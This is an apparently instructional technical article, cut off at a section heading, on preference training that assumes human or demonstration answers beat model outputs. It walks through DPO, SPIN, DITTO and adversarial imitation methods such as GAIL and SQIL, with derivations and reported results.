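# Training signals that assume human data is better than model output, and what they teach once models improve

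## How a training label can be inferred from who wrote the text

Developers often train a language model to give better answers by using pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Usually a person, or another model acting as judge, has read both and chosen. Some training methods instead infer the label from who wrote each answer. The developer takes an answer that a human or some other expert has already written, has the model produce its own, and marks the expert's as better without anyone comparing the two. These labels are mostly right while the model is weaker than the expert. As the model improves, its own answer becomes the better one on more and more questions, but the developer still trains it to prefer the expert's.

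Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, print one such pair. The prompt asks which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton. The dataset answer, which they treat as human, begins with a disclaimer about lacking current data, then names buses as the historical favourite and mentions the city's trains and taxis. The model's answer puts cars first with 55% of commuters, then public transport with 23%, bicycles with 12% and walking with 10%. The dataset answer is headed "Chosen" and the model's answer "Rejected". Nobody had to read either answer to assign these labels, because a script sampled one model answer for each prompt in the dataset and put every dataset answer on the chosen side.

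Chen and colleagues suspect that the percentages are invented, and they are probably right, but the label would have been the same if the figures had come from a census. Walk Wheel Cycle Trust's *Southampton City Region Walking and Cycling Index 2025* reports that 47% of residents drive on five or more days a week, while 10% use public transport that often. Those figures are recent and cover all travel, so they don't settle how people commute, but they make buses look like the wrong answer. A careful annotator could prefer either text, depending on how serious they considered an invented statistic compared with a wrong fact.

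### Terms

A *demonstration* is an example of the task done by a human, or by an expert system standing in for one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) counts answers from a strong model such as GPT-4 as expert data, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) allows the expert to be "human or otherwise". The bus answer was also written by a model. It comes from UltraChat, a corpus of about 1.4 million dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The *reference data* is the whole set of demonstrations that a training signal treats as the better side.

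The model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$. (For a program learning a video game, $x$ is the state of the game and $y$ is an action.) A *policy sample* is an answer or action sequence that the policy produces during training. Two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, form a *preference pair*. If the marks are based on where the answers came from, and no one has compared the answers, they are *imputed labels*. These labels rest on the *ranking premise* that a demonstration is better than a policy sample. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) are unusually explicit about this premise in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, where the model's outputs are "presumed to be inferior to expert demonstrations".

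### Training on demonstrations alone

The simplest use of demonstrations involves no pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the policy to make the demonstrations more probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so in practice this means raising the probability of each token of the demonstration given the tokens before it. The loss is lowest when the policy produces answers with the same frequencies as the expert. A standard measure of how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ are from that match is the KL divergence,

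$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when they agree and grows as $p$ puts weight on answers that are rare under $q$. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising the fine-tuning loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the policy's.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore copies the reference data, faults included, but it never marks the model's own answers as bad, because its loss includes no samples from the model. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the reference bus answer lowers the total probability of all other answers, and the model's car answer may become slightly less likely as a result. Training on a preference pair raises the probability of the bus answer and specifically lowers that of the car answer. If the car answer was better, both methods train the model toward a mediocre answer,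 but the preference pair also trains it away from a good one.

### Training on pairs

To learn from pairs, developers need a link between the quality of two answers and the chance that a judge picks one over the other. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

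The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against". An answer has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the chances.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs an estimate of $r$. Developers fit it on preference pairs by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then comes reinforcement learning: the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores are only trustworthy for answers resembling those in the pairs, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away:

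$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy of the model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. (Its usual name is the reference model. It has nothing to do with the reference data.) The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form,

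$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so rewards reweight what the frozen model would have written anyway. Take two answers that are equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and one reward point apart. At $\beta = 1$ the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up about 22,000 times as likely.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the last formula around to express the reward through the policy. To get an answer's reward, divide its probability under the best policy by its probability under the frozen model, take the logarithm, multiply by $\beta$, and add a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula that extra term cancels, because both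 answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $s(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the frozen model, it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight that depends on how the policy currently ranks the pair, measured by how far each answer's probability has moved from its starting value. Every pair starts with a weight of one half because no probability has moved yet. The weight then shrinks for pairs the policy ranks as labelled and grows towards one for pairs it ranks the other way round.

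These formulas all take a winner and a loser as input, but not the reason the winner was chosen. Pairs that annotators compared and pairs that a script sorted by author therefore have the same format, and the same code trains on both. When annotators compare many near-ties, they split their votes, so the fitted reward gap is small. But an imputed label always favors the demonstration, so the fitted gap can be large even between answers of equal quality, as long as some feature of the text reveals which answer is the demonstration.

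### Source, likelihood and quality

Training on the Southampton pair relies on three claims about the chosen answer: a human wrote it (source), it is the sort of answer humans tend to write (likelihood), and it is better than the model's (quality). Each claim can be true without the others, but they are easy to confuse because good human data satisfies all three. The following answers to the prompt "Why is it hotter in summer?" illustrate the differences.

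| Answer | Human source | Likely among human answers | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-year-old: "Because the clouds melt in spring." | yes | no | no |
| A model: "Because the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer." | no | yes | no |
| A model: "At 50° north the noon Sun stands 63° high in June and 17° in December, so the ground gets about three times as much light at noon." | no | no | yes |

The middle answer is a common misconception, because the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. The last one is correct, and very few people would write it. A script that sorts by author would mark the child's answer as chosen over both of the others.

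Even when humans wrote all the data, likelihood is not a reliable measure of quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to identify the misconception, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject, as a perfect copy of the human distribution would.

A machine wrote the bus answer, so it fails on source. The answer is likely, at least relative to the dataset it came from, but its quality is doubtful. Of these three properties, a labelling script has access only to the source, which was described incorrectly in this case.

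### Why developers use imputed labels, and when the premise is reasonable

Inferring labels from authorship is attractive mainly because it saves annotators' time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour. They trained agents on nine Atari games using human play and comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In some runs, they also paired each early agent clip sent for annotation with a random clip of human play, and automatically labeled the human clip as preferred. Since each comparison involved two agent clips, the first 500 comparisons in their fullest schedule produced 1,000 additional labels. In one game, Private Eye, comparisons seriously harmed the agent unless these automatic labels accompanied them.

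Shaikh and colleagues' method starts from fewer than ten demonstrations by one person and generates as many pairs as the developer wants to sample. When used to train a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate particular authors, it beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 11 percentage points in win rate.

Imputed labels also make it easier to keep comparisons up to date. Comparisons lose value as training proceeds, because a model learns little from a pair built around a mistake it no longer makes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the human comparisons used for Llama 3's image understanding, the pool of models whose outputs annotators judged was updated weekly. With imputed labels, a developer can draw new samples from the current policy at every step and label them immediately.

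Whether it is reasonable to assume that the human data is better depends on the model and on what "better" means for the task. Ibarz and colleagues assumed it only for clips from the agent's first attempts, when it was most likely to be true. Chen and colleagues relied on it after seeing a persistent quality gap between their small model's answers and the dataset's. Shaikh and colleagues wanted a model to write as one particular person wants, and that person's own text is close to the best answer by definition. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an even safer method, in which a language model inserts deliberate errors into existing fine-tuning answers and the damaged copy becomes the rejected one. This label is also inferred without anyone comparing the texts, but it follows from how the rejected answer was made, so it remains valid as the policy improves.

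Even where the premise holds, it holds only on average. In Shaikh and colleagues' version, the expert's expected reward is at least as high as that of any other policy. But the labels are applied to individual answers. Suppose that demonstrations average 7 out of 10 and policy samples average 6, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The model's answer is then better in about 24% of pairs, and those pairs are all labeled wrongly even though the premise is true.

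The inequality also applies to every policy the learner might have, however good. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) found that a large group of older methods rely on the same ranking, in which the expert is at least as good as the learner. These methods include generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards the learner for passing as the expert. The ranking is easier to defend in imitation learning than when the aim is the best possible answer, because imitation learning generally aims to replicate the expert rather than outdo it, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note.

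For some language tasks, the assumption that human text is better than model output was already doubtful in 2023. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) asked crowd workers to choose between human-written and machine-written answers, and they often chose the machine's, whether it came from GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. Workers who preferred GPT-4 often cited its longer answers, more elegant writing and greater detail, while those who preferred the human answers liked their brevity. Length and polish can sway a judge without making an answer better, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a label inferred from who wrote the text replaces this kind of comparison, and in many cases the workers would have reversed the label.

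## Pairing human answers against the model's own answers

The Southampton pair comes from self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Chen and colleagues designed for models that have already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The developer needs only a set of prompts with demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample one answer to every prompt from the current policy.
2. Pair each sample with the dataset's answer to the same prompt, marking the dataset's answer as chosen and the sample as rejected.
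3. Train the policy on these pairs, using a loss very close to DPO's.
4. Begin again with the new policy, which now supplies the rejected answers.

### The two-player game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two versions of one model. The first player is the current policy, $\pi_t$, which writes answers. The second player scores answers with a function $f$ and aims to make the average gap $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$ large, where $y$ is the dataset's answer and $y'$ is the policy's. Maximising the gap directly would let the scores grow without limit, so they instead minimise the average of $\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)$, where $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ flattens out once the gap is wide.

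The writer then moves towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the old policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big).$$

This is the reinforcement learning objective from the previous section, with the score in place of the reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Its solution has the same form as before, $\pi \propto \pi_t\, e^{f/\lambda}$, so the score must equal $\lambda \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_t}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Chen and colleagues allow the scorer to use only scores of this form. Training the scorer then produces the next writer at the same time, and the game reduces to a single loss:

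$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi_{\text{data}},\; y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's answers come from. The formula is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the frozen model, which SPIN replaces every round.

What the score measures is different, though. In DPO it estimates the quality behind a judge's choices. For SPIN, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when

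$$f^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

An answer scores well if it is more common in the dataset than among the policy's samples, regardless of its quality. An excellent answer that is twice as common among the policy's samples as in the dataset will score below an awkward one that is equally common in both.

### Where training stops, and how far each round goes

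Theorem 5.2 in the same paper describes when training stops, assuming the model is flexible enough to reproduce the dataset's distribution exactly. If $\pi_t$ already equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$, it minimises the loss for every $\lambda$, so training doesn't change it. If the two differ, $\pi_t$ does not minimise the loss for some $\lambda$, so training with that $\lambda$ changes it.

The first half follows from symmetry. Once the policy matches the data, A is chosen over B as often as B is chosen over A, for any two answers A and B. A policy that favours A lowers the loss on half of these pairs and raises it on the other half, and because $\ell$ is convex, the increases outweigh the decreases. For the second half, Chen and colleagues consider replacing the policy with the data distribution in one step. At $\lambda = 0$ this gives the same loss as leaving the policy unchanged. As $\lambda$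 rises from zero, the loss after the replacement initially falls at a rate proportional to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{data}} \| \pi_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \| \pi_{\text{data}})$, which is positive whenever the distributions differ. The proof doesn't depend on why they differ, so training also changes a policy that differs from the data because it is better.

Theorem 5.4 gives the size of the move. Setting $\lambda \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_t}$ equal to the best score yields

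$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the new policy equals the data distribution after one round. A larger $\lambda$ moves it only part of the way there, and a smaller one overshoots. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the dataset gives answer A 60% of the time while the policy gives it 50%. After one round the policy gives A 52% of the time if $\lambda = 5$, 60% if $\lambda = 1$ and 98% if $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the next round overcorrects, and the policy almost never gives A.

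In general, each round of the formula multiplies the gap in log-odds between policy and data by $1 - 1/\lambda$, so the policy converges to the data only if $\lambda$ is above one half. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that for $\lambda \geq 1$, each round shrinks the KL divergence from the data to the policy to at most $1 - 1/\lambda$ of its previous value.

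In every round but the last, Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$, far outside that range. Their policy probably avoided such swings because a small learning rate and only two passes over the pairs in each round kept it far from minimising the loss. The theorem is a better guide to the direction in which training moves the policy than to how far it moves.

### What SPIN achieved

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. They measured progress by the average score on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Most of the improvement came from two of these, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

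| | Average | Gain | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 43.73 | 26.76 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | +2.66 | 49.18 | 35.10 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | +1.32 | 55.17 | 35.78 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | +0.85 | 54.91 | 38.06 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | +0.19 | 54.90 | 38.97 |

One more pass of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.23, so the rejected samples added something that the demonstrations alone no longer provided. DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached 61.31, and SPIN passed that score in its second round. Yuan, Chen and colleagues later applied the same method to image generators in *Self-Play Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-image Generation* and reported that it beat methods based on human preferences by the second round.

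Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. That fits the theory, but their settings would have shrunk the gains anyway. They cut the learning rate by a factor of five for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. The model could still improve, since running DPO on the GPT-4-judged pairs after the fourth round raised the average to 64.05 and TruthfulQA by another five points.

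The paper's sample answers give some idea of what the policy learned. One round after the Southampton pair, the policy had dropped its percentages and opened with a disclaimer about its data, as the dataset's answer does. Asked about economic growth in Horsham, the third-round policy also opened with a disclaimer, but then cited a 2019 PwC report forecasting growth of 2.3% a year. That may well be made up too. If so, the policy had learned to open with a disclaimer more reliably than it had learned to avoid inventing figures. Other changes were real improvements. One prompt asked whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place, and included a text showing that they were not. The policy answered incorrectly until the second round and correctly from then on.

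The SPIN paper refers to human data throughout, but its target answers come from UltraChat, which is machine-generated. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant. SPIN's main result therefore comes from training a small model towards a stronger one. It was plausible that the stronger model's answers were better than the small model's own, but the result gives little evidence of how well human text would have worked as the target.

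Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the trained model, and suggest a changing target to get past it. Zeng and colleagues likewise call the outcome of SPIN a "demonstration-level policy". The ceiling in these experiments was the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which frontier models passed long ago.

### DITTO: ranking the model's own checkpoints

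SPIN used tens of thousands of demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues built DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for cases where one person supplies a handful. Their benchmark had seven texts per author. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the demonstrations. It then alternates between sampling ten answers for each demonstration and training for ten steps with the DPO loss.

Like SPIN, DITTO ranks the demonstrations above every policy sample. It also assumes that the policy improves from one round to the next. Together, the two assumptions give a complete ranking,

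$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0,$$

where $D_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $D_i$ is the set of samples from round $i$. Any two levels can supply a preference pair. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against a current sample, 20% set a demonstration against an older sample, and 10% set a later sample against an earlier one.

The second assumption adds pairs between checkpoints, in which the chosen answer isn't a demonstration. If the same seven texts were the chosen side of every pair, the policy could reduce the loss by memorising them and making everything else less likely. The checkpoint pairs reduce the likelihood of the earliest samples most, so the policy also learns to distinguish among its own answers. Four rounds of sampling from seven demonstrations give 280 pairs that include a demonstration and up to 4,200 pairs between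 checkpoints.

The measured benefit of the checkpoint pairs is small. Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which of two texts sounded more like the author. On students' emails and blog posts, DITTO won 70.1% of comparisons when trained with the pairs and 68.1% when trained without them.

The assumption fails whenever a round makes the policy worse, and Shaikh and colleagues offer no guarantee against that. In their tests, the win rate fell slightly in the second round and declined again when they ran more than six rounds. After such a decline, the checkpoint pairs have the worse, later samples on the chosen side, so training on them pushes the policy further in the direction of its last change, a bit like momentum. Keeping these pairs to a tenth of each batch limits the damage.

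DITTO's two assumptions can also fail separately. If a policy is already better than its demonstrations but still improving from round to round, the labels that rank later checkpoints' samples above earlier ones' remain right on average, while the labels that rank demonstrations above current samples are wrong on average.

Shaikh and colleagues do consider this possibility, and prove a condition under which DITTO beats its demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the highest achievable value of reward minus KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the policy that achieves it, $\hat\pi$ the policy that DITTO produces and $\bar r_E$ the average reward of the demonstrations. The trained policy is better than the demonstrations if

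$$J^* - \bar r_E \;>\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The condition is roughly that the best achievable policy is good enough and that DITTO gets close enough to it. Under the ranking premise, no policy can beat the expert on average, so the condition can hold only if that premise is false or the seven demonstrations happen to be below the expert's usual standard.

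This conflict matters little for imitating a particular person, because the policy's samples are initially very unlike that person's writing. When one of the researchers labelled 500 pairs of model answers by hand, DPO on those labels still did worse than DITTO with four demonstrations by the same person. Comparing two samples that both sound nothing like the author reveals little about how the author writes. However, the strong push towards one person's writing also made DITTO's models forget some of their general skills, and they often responded to programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code."

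*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a prompting method with no training often beats DITTO at matching an author's style, although the prompting method ran on much stronger models, including GPT-4o.

### Choices in building the pairs

SPIN and DITTO use almost the same loss, but they build their pairs differently.

| | SPIN | DITTO |
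|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50,000 | 7 per author |
| Samples per demonstration each round | 1 | 10 |
| New samples | after two passes over the pairs | every 10 training steps |
| Older rejected answers | previous round's only | all earlier rounds' |
| Frozen model in the loss | replaced each round | fixed |
| $\lambda$ | 0.1, then 5 in the last round | 0.05 |

These choices matter a lot when data is scarce. With seven demonstrations per author, SPIN had a lower average win rate than plain supervised fine-tuning in Shaikh and colleagues' tests (51.6% against 56.8% on the students' writing, and 62.1% against 73.9% on news articles).

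Resampling is one of the more important choices. When Shaikh and colleagues drew all of DITTO's samples at the start, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. In SPIN, extra passes over the first round's pairs raised the score only to a plateau below what a second round of fresh samples reached. Generating fresh samples also takes fairly little time. Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 in about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with more than four hours to train on them.

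Resampling also brings training to a halt as the policy nears the data. Each answer is then chosen about as often as it is rejected, so the updates cancel on average. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attribute instability in SPIN's later rounds to this fading signal. Without resampling, the updates don't cancel when the policy matches the data. If every rejected answer comes from the starting policy, and that policy is also the frozen model, the loss is lowest at the point that Theorem 5.4 gives for a single round. In the two-answer example with $\lambda = 0.1$, that means the policy gives answer A 98% of the time, however long training runs.

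Developers can also keep older samples as rejected answers. Chen and colleagues' released code adds the previous round's pairs to the new ones, for a total of 100,000 pairs per round from the second round on. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, using a 2-billion-parameter model and a variant of SPIN that adds a mild pull towards the starting model. After three rounds, the leaderboard average was 47.60 with rejected answers from the two latest policies and 46.69 with answers from the latest alone.

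More than half of that difference comes from GSM8K, where the gap was 3.1 points. The two setups were identical in the first round because there was no older policy to draw on, yet their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points. The benefit is therefore plausible but not well established. DITTO gives somewhat stronger support, since its win rate fell to 63.6% without the pairs comparing demonstrations with older samples.

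When the policy is close to the human data, older samples are more often correctly labeled "rejected" because they are usually worse than current ones. They also change where training stops. If the rejected answers come from all past policies, early mistakes are more common among them than among the chosen answers, even when the current policy matches the data exactly. Training therefore pushes the policy past the data and further away from those mistakes. This effect fades as the policy settles if only the previous round's samples stay in the mix.

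The KL term requires choosing the size of $\lambda$ and the frozen model. Chen and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ as the policy approaches the data, because a larger $\lambda$ moves each round's target closer to the current policy. But SPIN replaces the frozen model every round, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, not how far it moves in total. DITTO keeps the frozen model fixed. When Shaikh and colleagues updated it as SPIN does, the win rate dropped to 45.8%, the largest drop from any change they tried, and they suspect overfitting was the cause.

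A fixed frozen model also changes where training comes to rest. With fresh samples, and leaving aside DITTO's extra pairs, the updates balance when $\lambda \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}}{\pi}$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}},$$

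a weighted geometric average of the data and the frozen model. At DITTO's setting of 0.05 the data has about 95% of the weight, and at $\lambda = 1$ the two count equally.

Alami and colleagues tried using a blend of the previous policy and the starting model as the frozen model. When the previous policy's weight was below 0.8, the trained policy stayed so close to the starting model that its scores barely rose from round to round, and they settled on a weight of 0.95. If the starting model is already better than the dataset in some respect, a stronger pull toward the starting model preserves more of that advantage, but also more of its faults, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved.

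## Rewarding the model for passing as the human

In SPIN and DITTO, the score that separates demonstrations from policy samples comes only from the policy's own probabilities. An older family of methods trains a separate classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell the two apart, again using imputed labels, and uses its output as a reward. The policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator mistakes its sample for a demonstration.

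The SPIN and DITTO losses raise the probability of the demonstration's exact wording. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward only requires a score for whatever the policy produced, so the policy can reach an answer in a way that no demonstration shows, such as through a page of trial and error.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed the method, GAIL, for agents that control simulated bodies. Simply copying the expert's action in each recorded state often fails on such tasks, because a small error can take the agent somewhere the expert never went, where it has no guidance and its next error takes it further away. GAIL instead trains the agent to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there over whole runs.

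Their discriminator looks at one state $s$ and action $a$ at a time. If $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that the expert produced them, training minimises

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The first term is large when expert actions get a low probability, and the second when the policy's actions get a high one. The policy's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which is 0.11 when $D$ is 0.1, 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $D$ is 0.9. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round and treat its logarithm as a cost, which comes to the same thing.)

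Each round then has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator on these and on the expert's.
3. Update the policy to increase its total future reward, with a limit on how far it can move in one step.

The third step counts future reward, so an action can be worth taking just because it leads back to situations covered by the human demonstrations. This is how GAIL avoids the compounding errors of plain copying.

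Ho and Ermon prove that, apart from an optional bonus for randomness, this game minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the expert's distribution of states and actions and the policy's. Once the two match, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every action then earns 0.69, so no change to the policy can raise its reward. Like SPIN, GAIL therefore stops changing the policy once its behaviour matches the data it is trained to imitate.

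The experts in Ho and Ermon's nine control tasks were also programs, trained on the tasks' true rewards. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder simulated bodies. On the hardest, a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while plain copying never got above 60% of expert performance. Plain copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a simple arm to a target.

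Later methods keep the loop but convert the discriminator's output into a reward differently. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list several conversions. With an ideal discriminator, three of them give these rewards:

| Reward | Action 10 times as common in the expert's data | Equally common | Action 10 times as common in the policy's data |
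|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ (AIRL) | 2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −0.10 | −0.69 | −2.40 |

All three favour actions that are underrepresented in the policy's behaviour, but they differ greatly in how they treat actions the expert never takes. GAIL's reward for such an action can't fall below zero, which is 0.69 less than the reward at a perfect match. The other two conversions have no lower limit, so they much more strongly discourage any good action that the policy discovers but the demonstrations lack.

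### Replacing the classifier with fixed rewards

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) showed that the discriminator isn't essential. Its method, soft Q imitation learning, gives every demonstration step a reward of 1 and every step of the agent's own experience a reward of 0. The agent learns from batches split equally between the two.

It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, roughly the total reward that will follow, and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When a racing car has left the track, turning back earns no immediate reward, but it leads towards states where the demonstrations earned 1, so turning back still gets a high value.

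Reddy and colleagues tested this by starting the car at a right angle to the track, which never happened in the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375 on average, compared with 480 for the expert, −45 for plain copying and −97 for a version of GAIL. GAIL also failed from the normal starting position, where it scored −66, while SQIL and the expert both scored 704. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images.

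SQIL's constant rewards average out to what an ideal discriminator would output, without the need to train one. The agent's own steps always receive a reward of 0, even when they imitate the demonstrations perfectly. But when the same action appears in both the demonstration half and the agent half of the batches, its average reward is the share of those appearances that come from demonstrations. An action that makes up 10% of the demonstration steps and 40% of the agent's steps receives 0.2 on average, the same number an ideal discriminator trained on those batches would output.

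As the agent improves, more of its expert-like steps enter the data with a reward of 0, and the average reward for imitating the expert falls. Reddy and colleagues train on equal numbers of demonstration steps and agent steps, which keeps that average from falling below one half. Without that balance, an agent with data from 1,000 demonstration steps and 99,000 perfect imitations would earn an average of 0.01 for behaving like the expert. They also recommend stopping training once the loss has settled. An action that the expert never takes earns a reward of 0, however good it is, and can gain value only by leading to states that the expert visits.

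### Adapting the discriminator to text

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A discriminator could reward every token, but scoring the finished answer is usually more stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares rewards at every token, at every fifteenth token and only at the end. The single reward at the end worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

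The developer also has to decide whether to give the discriminator one answer or two. With one, it has to predict what an expert would have written for that prompt, which becomes hard as the policy improves. With the expert's answer as well, it can compare the two directly, and features that come from the prompt rather than the author cancel out.

A third choice is how much of each answer to show the discriminator. In GAD, a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one, the discriminator reads the whole answer. This preserves every sign of quality, along with accidental signs of who wrote it, such as a favourite opening phrase. Reducing each answer to a few chosen features removes most of the accidental signs, but also any quality the features don't measure.

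The developer can train the discriminator once and freeze it, or keep retraining it as the policy changes. Freezing it takes less compute and avoids the instability of training two models against each other. But a frozen discriminator has only learned to detect how the early policy differs from the demonstrations, and the later policy may differ in other ways.

RARO compares pairs of full answers, while PARED scores one answer at a time from eight features. Both keep updating the discriminator.

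### RARO: a critic that can call a tie

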